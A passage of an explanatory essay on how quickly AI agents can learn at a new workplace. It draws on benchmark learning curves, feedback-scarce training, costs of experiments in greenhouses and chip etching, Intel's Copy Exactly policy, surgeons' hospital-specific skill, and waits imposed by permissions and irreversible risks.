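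*S*(*t*) = *S*max ÷ (1 + (*t*mid ÷ *t*)^*β*)

Here *S*(*t*) is the average score after *t* hours, and *S*max is the ceiling the curve approaches. *t*mid is the time it takes to get halfway there. *β* sets how concentrated the progress is around that time.

Suppose *S*max is 60, *t*mid is 2 hours and *β* is 1. The average score after 2 hours is 60 ÷ (1 + 1) = 30, and after 12 hours it is 60 ÷ (1 + 2/12) = 51. The last ten of those hours add 21 points, and another twelve would add only 4. If *β* were 2, the score would be 3.5 instead of 12 after half an hour, and 58 instead of 51 after 12 hours.

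Real agents also made most of their progress early. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models in the main test, averaged 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve.

The researchers suggest that what an agent has already worked out helps it with the next step, so progress is slow when it knows little. Progress slows again near the end because little remains to find. If *x* is the share of the attainable score the agent has reached, the rate of progress is proportional to *x* × (1 − *x*), which is largest at the halfway point. They measure this rate against the logarithm of time because they assume that each further level of difficulty multiplies the searching required. The explanation is plausible, but three other S-shaped curves fitted the data almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39.

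The curve is less useful to someone running a single site than its precision suggests, because it averages many tasks. Individual tasks show long plateaus, sudden jumps and sometimes setbacks. Although the researchers could predict the 12-hour average to within a point from the first six and a half hours, nobody could use the curve to predict when an agent at a particular clinic would work out how the clinic handles referrals.

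### Is it learning or more attempts?

A best-so-far score never falls, so occasional luck would raise it even if an agent learned nothing. To test whether learning mattered, *EdgeBench* ran Opus 4.8 on each of 17 tasks both for twelve continuous hours, with everything kept, and in six separate two-hour attempts, each from scratch. The continuous run scored 43.0, and the best of the six attempts scored 36.1.

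Luck therefore can't account for all of the improvement, but it is harder to say how much of the 6.9-point difference comes from learning. The continuous run kept its unfinished work as well as its experience, and a program that takes five hours to write is hard to finish in two, however well the agent understands the task. But the agent could also learn during each two-hour attempt, and the comparison doesn't count that learning.

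The researchers also estimate that the speed of learning doubles about every three months. They chose 18 tasks on which different models made similarly poor first attempts, averaging about 7 points, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. The improvement grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A larger share of the newer models' submissions beat their previous best, so the gain did not come simply from submitting more often.

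This is good evidence of a rapid rise, but a weak basis for predicting its future pace, because it covers less than a year and only 18 tasks, and scores can't go above 100. Models that make similar first attempts may also differ in what they know. A newer model might, for instance, know more about signal processing but be able to use that knowledge only after the first error message shows what is wrong. That would be just as useful to a site as faster learning, since experienced newcomers adapt quickly in the same way.

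### Feedback is rarely this good

One *EdgeBench* run shows how much these agents depend on the judge. GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted its work 224 times in 12 hours, and only 27 submissions improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The judge scored five parts of the analysis separately, so the agent could see that its weakest part was the motion of the two black holes. It concentrated on that part for an hour and raised the part's score from 64 to 89. Its total score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over the whole run.

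No manager would mark 224 drafts of the same report, which would take about 75 hours at twenty minutes each. In most workplaces, people react once to each piece of work, often vaguely, and then move on. An agent there may improve much more slowly than the curve suggests, even if it uses each piece of feedback equally well. Unlike running a judge program, real-world trials can also be slow, expensive or dangerous.

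*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested how agents learn when feedback is scarce. The agents worked through 1,800 AI research tasks or 2,000 office tasks, such as finding the right spreadsheets and producing a formatted workbook. They attempted each task once, then received one score and one comment from an AI that played the user and followed a marking scheme. The main tests used Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small model that a firm might run on its own machines.

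The main difficulty was what Tan and colleagues call an exploration bottleneck. An agent that scores 40 out of 100 can tell that its approach was poor, but not what a better one would have looked like. Even after scoring 80, it can't tell whether another approach would have scored 95. In a game, the agent could find out by playing again.

Their remedy is to explore in private after the user has gone:

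1. The system saves a copy of the files as they were before the task.
2. The agent delivers its work, and the user gives a score and a comment.
3. The agent makes seven more attempts at the same task, each in its own copy of the files.
4. A frozen copy of the original model uses the user's feedback to write a marking scheme, then scores the seven attempts.
5. Training changes the weights to favour whatever the better attempts did.

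This table shows how much each method raised the average score over the whole series of tasks, compared with the same model without learning:

| Method | How it uses experience | Research tasks | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSkill | Writes reusable instructions | −1.1 | −6.5 |
| CASCADE | Retrieves past successes as examples | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | Trains the weights on the one scored attempt | +5.6 | −0.4 |
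| Private exploration | Trains the weights on seven further attempts | +10.7 | +4.5 |

Saved instructions did harm when they did not fit the task. Training on the single scored attempt helped with research tasks but not with office work. Doubling that training still did not match private exploration on the research tasks, which supports the claim that the agents lacked alternatives to learn from.

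The model tends to mark its own attempts too generously, but this does no harm if it is equally generous to all seven, because training uses only the differences between their marks. Errors that vary between attempts matter more. Tan and colleagues prove that choosing among extra attempts is worthwhile if the best one beats a single attempt, on average, by more than twice the largest such error. For example, if the best of seven scores 20 points higher on average, choosing still helps as long as every such error is below 10 points. In a shorter test, the trained model still beat the untrained one when 80% of the user's feedback was misleading.

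The gains are small compared with those in the games, and they required many tasks. Private exploration came close to the final result of REINFORCE++ after about 500 pieces of feedback. At ten tasks a day, that would take 50 working days, which looks more like the slow learning Hugh-Jones expects than adaptation from a few examples.

But this comes from small models, and the strongest agents of December 2026 would probably need far less. Tan and colleagues found that small models often failed to read their saved instructions or could not follow them. That may explain why the methods with fixed weights did so badly, and it is little evidence of how a frontier model with good notes would do. Even the small model did fairly well on new office tasks when given retrieved examples, scoring 45.6, compared with 46.8 for private exploration and 40.2 without learning.

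Private exploration also works only for the part of a job that a computer can copy. With a saved folder, the agent can build the same workbook seven different ways. But the folder contains no copy of the purchasing office, so the agent could write seven versions of an order in private and still not learn which ones the clerks would send back on a Friday afternoon.

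## When observations are slow, costly or controlled by other people

An AI that needs very few observations can still take months to collect them, because thinking faster doesn't speed up the people it has to wait for, such as clerks in a purchasing office.

### The time floor

The minimum time depends on how many rounds of trials have to follow one another:

minimum time = number of successive rounds × delay per round

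If each round of observations has a two-week delay, six rounds take 84 days, however capable the learner is. A person who needs a day to plan each round would take 90 days, so a machine that plans instantly would finish only 7% sooner. Thinking speed matters more when trials are quick. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a search for better catalysts in which people spent 34.7 hours on reasoning over 160 experiments. A language model spent about one hour and ran experiments at twice the rate.

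One round can contain many trials if the site has room for them. In the earlier example of a blockage in one of 1,024 sections of pipe, engineers might be able to read pressure gauges only once a night. With one gauge, they would halve the number of possible locations each night, and with three they would cut it to a quarter.

| Gauges read each night | Nights needed | Total readings |
|---|---|---|
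| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

More gauges save nights but waste readings, because the engineers have to place each gauge before they know what the others will show.

A good first guess can save rounds and samples. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026), agents tuned a simulated process that builds up a thin film layer by layer, by finding how long to expose the surface to each of two gases. On the slowest process, an agent using OpenAI's o3 model needed 26 samples in eight rounds from a poor first guess, and ten samples in four rounds from a better one. GPT-5 needed only 18 samples in six rounds from the poor guess, but it tended to judge the process optimised too early, when the film was growing at an average of 86% of the maximum rate.

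Parallel trials also need several copies of whatever the learner is testing. A plant with one production line can try only one setting at a time. A doctor adjusting a patient's dose has to see how that patient responds before changing it again. A farmer may have ten fields, but they all get the same summer weather, so the farmer learns little about how a crop would do in a drier summer.

Ding and Feng (2026), in *SlowLab*, put language models in charge of a simulated greenhouse with four compartments. A crop takes 180 days, so a year has room for two rounds. The agent chooses settings such as temperature and lighting, and at the end of the year it recommends one combination, which the researchers score in three other years' weather. The crop variety and the building differ from site to site, and the agent has to discover their properties by growing crops. These are the average profits over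 48 sites, in euros per square metre and before some fixed costs:

| Method | Before any experiments | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |
| Standard grower's setting | 29.34 | no experiments |
| Bayesian optimisation, starting from the grower's setting | 29.34 | 33.62 |

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. It did much better than the three language models, which after a year of experiments did about as well as a setting that required no experiments. All three are low-cost models, and two ran with reasoning switched off or tightly limited, so the strongest agents of late 2026 might do far better. The comparison was also uneven, because only the optimiser had the grower's setting.

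The language models planted all four compartments together, waited for the harvest, and planted all four again, so readings from the growing crops never influenced what they planted. Staggering the crops would have let those readings influence later plantings, but a compartment planted more than a day late has no time for a second full crop. The optimiser staggered some of its crops, yet neither it nor the language models got better results with mid-season readings than without them.

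### What it costs to tune a chip-making process

Money can limit trials as much as time does. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) compared engineers and algorithms by cost-to-target, the amount a learner spends on trials before it meets the specification. The researchers worked at Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories.

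The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide using plasma. A recipe set 11 controls, including pressure, power and gas flows, and six measurements of the result all had to fall within tolerance. Real wafers would have made the contest too expensive, so the players used a simulator that charged them realistic prices:

cost = $1,000 × (number of recipes tested + number of batches)

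A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target. Six process engineers with doctorates took part. The three with more than seven years' experience needed about half as much money as the three with less than one year. The best engineer spent $105,000, which would buy 84 recipes in 21 batches at the engineers' average of four recipes per batch.

The three algorithms were versions of Bayesian optimisation that started with no knowledge of plasma. Each made 100 attempts, and only 13 of the 300 attempts cost less than the best engineer's. The researchers let one attempt continue, and it met the target at a cost of $739,000. It tested 32 random recipes and then one recipe per batch, so it must have needed roughly 350 batches. It cost seven times as much as the best engineer's attempt but took about 17 times as many batches.

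The cheapest method was for the engineer to start and an algorithm to finish. The researchers gave the algorithms the best engineer's results up to one of five handover points, along with the narrower range the engineer had chosen for each control. The narrower ranges alone made a random recipe 90 times as likely to succeed. After the earliest handover, the algorithms still wasted trials and usually cost more than the engineer alone. When the handover came late, the engineer had already paid for many trials that brought little progress. Costs were lowest at the middle handover point, where the best algorithm met the target for a median of $52,000.

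The engineers' knowledge helped most at the start, when they had to find a promising region among trillions of combinations. They struggled near the target to get all six measurements right at once, perhaps because they nearly always changed only one or two controls at a time, whereas the algorithms changed many together.

Halving the cost may not have saved much time, however. If the engineer spent $20,000 on 16 recipes in four batches before handing over, the remaining $32,000 would pay for 16 batches of one recipe each. That would make 20 batches in all, compared with 21 for the engineer working alone.

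Kanarik and colleagues expect the balance to shift towards algorithms when a process only needs retuning, such as after a move to another machine. The approximate settings are then already known and only need fine adjustment. This is the case most like a new site.

### Newer learners

The algorithms' poor scores from 2023 are weak evidence about current AI, because those algorithms lacked a language model's background knowledge. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the difference. A language model with fixed weights had ten trials per case to improve recipes that correct distortions in lithography, which prints circuit patterns on wafers with light. A commercial simulation tool measured how far the worst edge was out of place.

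On one type of layer, the language-model agent cut the average worst error from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres. Bayesian optimisation reached only 17.9, but it could adjust only settings chosen in advance, whereas the agent could write new rules for particular shapes. Other agents that could also write rules did no better than 16.5. The agent that reached 5.4 reviewed each result and revised its notes on what worked and where. When it could not revise the notes, it reached 8.1. On the other type of layer, the error fell less, from 22.1 to 15.7 nanometres, and preventing revisions to the notes made little difference.

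*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) covers a task closer to Kanarik's, but its comparison with earlier results needs more caution. Gu and colleagues report that their method found an etching recipe in five iterations, compared with 20 for an engineer working with an algorithm and 84 for a senior engineer. They took the last two figures from Kanarik's study but ran their own method on a different simulation, built from artificial data. The 84 also appears to be a number of recipes rather than iterations, and the engineer tested those recipes in about 21 rounds.

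There is less evidence from real equipment. Möller and colleagues had a language model set up and supervise Bayesian optimisation on a robotic chemistry system. It raised the yield of a reaction from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments over five days. The campaign cost less than one directed by people and used much less starting material.

This resembles Kanarik's division of labour, with a language model in the expert's place. Möller and colleagues give reasons for keeping the optimiser. In one study they review, language-model agents did about as well when the experimental results were shuffled, so they must have been relying on background knowledge. In the catalyst search, the language model tested a narrow range of mixtures and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. A team of experts with the same 160 experiments found a more active catalyst than the model's two runs did on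 average. An agent that relies on background knowledge can therefore appear to learn quickly at a typical site but do badly at an unusual one.

### Getting the evidence somewhere else

A learner can avoid some slow trials by practising in simulation, but someone has to build the simulator and check it against reality. Gu and colleagues' count of five iterations excludes the data they used to train an emulator (a fast imitation of the machine) and all the practice their method did on it. A simulator also can't include unmeasured peculiarities of the site.

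Better sensors provide more information from each trial. Measuring a part's length, for example, provides more than recording whether it passed or failed. But better sensors cost money to install and maintain, and more data is not always more useful. The greenhouse sensors in *SlowLab* recorded eight kinds of measurement every five minutes, but this did not improve anyone's final choice. Instruments can also go wrong. In another of Möller's experiments, a measurement failed partway through, and the agent had to notice and correct the problem before it could trust its results.

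Evidence from similar sites may offer the most benefit for its cost. The standard setting in *SlowLab* came from other simulated greenhouses. With no local trials, it beat the language models' first recommendations by one to four euros per square metre. In a pilot, an ordinary version of Bayesian optimisation that did not start from this setting ended up below it. But someone must already have paid for the earlier trials and be willing to share the results, which a competitor may not be. The sites must also be alike in the ways that affect the results.

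### Making sites alike

A company that owns several sites can remove the differences between them. Intel calls this "Copy Exactly!". In Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), former Intel chairman Craig Barrett recalls that the company once had six plants running nominally the same technology with different equipment and recipes, which made it nearly impossible to move a product between them. He decided to make the plants identical, including the paint, tiles and air conditioning. When one of his 21 senior managers asked whether they would get a vote, he said they would, but that his own vote would outweigh all of theirs combined.

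Finding out which differences are harmless would take trials, which is a reason to copy even the paint. Copying everything also carries over whatever tacit knowledge is built into the equipment and layout, without anyone having to put it into words. *Manufacturing Capital*, from Intel's 2020 report, describes the same approach, in which a central development plant transfers each new process identically to every factory.

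The company pays for this in lost improvements. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, model a factory whose knowledge of its process changes like this:

knowledge = starting knowledge + *a* × learning effort − *b* × changes to the recipe

Here *a* is how easily staff learn the process, and *b* is how much of their knowledge each change to the recipe makes out of date. A better recipe lowers costs in the long run, but staff have to relearn part of the process. In the model, freezing the recipe for a while is best when staff begin with little understanding, learning is difficult, and the product has a short life with fast-growing demand. Freezing can be best even if the changes cost nothing.

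Copying also commits new factories to the equipment the development plant used. Terwiesch and Xu quote an equipment supplier's marketing director who said Intel had some of the most outdated machines in the business. Most competitors preferred to keep changing their processes. The evidence that copying worked is suggestive but thin, because it comes from comparing one generation of Intel's technology before the policy with one after it, and because the Intel Foundation helped fund the research.

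Barrett says the policy also drives many employees "nuts", because they can't adjust their own plant to make it run better. Copying doesn't help when a process doesn't yet work well anywhere. In 2020, Intel delayed its 7-nanometre processors mainly because too few of the chips worked.

### What surgeons could not take with them

Two hospitals with identical operating theatres would still have different staff. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done there, but not significantly with the number done elsewhere.

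An earlier version, Huckman and Pisano's *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), covers more than 38,000 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and for the recent record of each surgeon and hospital. When a surgeon had done about 18 more operations at the same hospital in the previous quarter, the predicted death rate was about 1.5% instead of 1.8%. Ten more operations at other hospitals made almost no difference.

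This could be explained by familiarity with the hospital's staff and equipment, or by influence, since a surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business may get its best nurses and anaesthetists. To test for influence, Huckman and Pisano added each surgeon's share of the hospital's operations to the analysis. Operations at the same hospital still predicted better results, which favours familiarity. But the difference between experience there and experience elsewhere was no longer statistically significant. Surgeons did few operations at their other hospitals, so the data could not rule out that experience elsewhere helped about as much.

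Good results could also lead to more operations, if a hospital sends more patients to surgeons who do well there. Using the previous quarter's operations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Some surgeons and teams may also have worked well together from the first day. A later analysis of Pennsylvania's data for 2000 found more readmissions among patients whose surgeons worked at several hospitals, which fits the familiarity explanation but doesn't prove it.

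The effect is also modest. Huckman and Pisano estimate that if a surgeon who divided operations 60 to 40 between two hospitals moved them all to the main one, the death rate would fall from 3.0% to about 2.7%. A fully trained surgeon seems to bring most of the necessary skill to a new hospital, but in heart surgery even a small gap in skill leads to some deaths. Across the state, having each surgeon operate at only one hospital might have prevented about 12 deaths a year out of 598.

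### What an AI could ask for, and what it would have to wait for

Much of a surgeon's familiarity with a hospital is information. An AI could read the protocols and stock lists before its first case, and ask each anaesthetist how they like to work. It might learn in a day what a visiting surgeon picks up over months. Staff may be less willing to tell it which colleague makes mistakes under pressure.

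Reading can't replace the time other people need to learn about a newcomer. Huckman and Pisano note that well-practised surgical teams can often operate with very little talking. The nurse hands over an instrument before the surgeon asks for it because the nurse has learned the surgeon's habits. Even Byrnes's skilled immigrant, who learns a new job quickly, has to wait for colleagues to get used to working with her. An AI has an advantage over her when a nurse has already worked with the same system at another hospital and knows its habits. The advantage would shrink whenever the developer released a model that behaved differently.

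People also have to trust a newcomer's choices before they act on them. Kanarik and colleagues warn that engineers may find it hard to accept recipes they don't understand, especially as algorithms sometimes choose trials that look wasteful but are meant to help them learn. An engineer who steps in too soon can raise the cost of the whole search. An agent that explains its trials may win trust sooner, but only if its explanations turn out to be right.

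Needing permission can itself set a minimum on how long an observation takes. In Möller's chemistry system, the agent could plan a whole campaign, but a technician had to certify the layout of the vials before any reaction could start. If the technician goes home at six, a campaign that is ready at seven has to wait until morning.

Some permissions depend on a track record. Suppose a hospital lets an agent issue routine orders only after it has handled 300 in a row without an error, with a pharmacist checking each one. At ten orders a day, this takes 30 working days, even if the agent knew everything it needed on the first day. Only the hospital can decide whether to accept a record from similar hospitals instead. The wait is useful because checking an agent can take more cases than teaching it.

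### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Irreversible mistakes limit how boldly a newcomer can test, even when it has permission. Suppose a change to a plant's settings has an even chance of raising output by 5%, and the operators can reverse it if it doesn't help. One trial then risks little output. Now add a 1% chance that the change wrecks equipment worth 100 weeks of output. The average gain is 2.5% of a week's output each week (0.5 × 5%), and the average loss is one week's output (1% × 100), so the gain takes 40 weeks to make up for the average loss. Twenty such trials would carry an 18% chance of wrecking the equipment.

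The learner can't safely measure this risk by trying. As with the macrophage slides, ruling out a 1% risk takes about 300 trials without an accident. If the risk is 1%, there is a 95% chance that at least one of those trials wrecks the equipment. The learner has to get most of what it knows about such risks from other sources, such as an engineering calculation, the manufacturer's limits, accidents at other plants or an operator who remembers a near miss.

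*SlowLab* has a milder form of this problem. An agent can't revise a crop's settings after planting, and it loses the whole crop if it stops early. The successful optimiser began with the standard setting in one compartment and variations on it in another. It then searched only near the best settings so far and recommended only settings it had tested. Ding and Feng did not measure how much this caution contributed, but it suits a site where every trial takes half a year.

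A learner can sometimes make a trial reversible with extra work or equipment. It can copy a database before changing it, or try a new cleaning chemical on a spare length of pipe. It can also test a new recipe in one tank out of ten, which risks a tenth of the output and leaves nine tanks for comparison. An AI advising a surgeon during an operation has no spare patient on which to test its advice.
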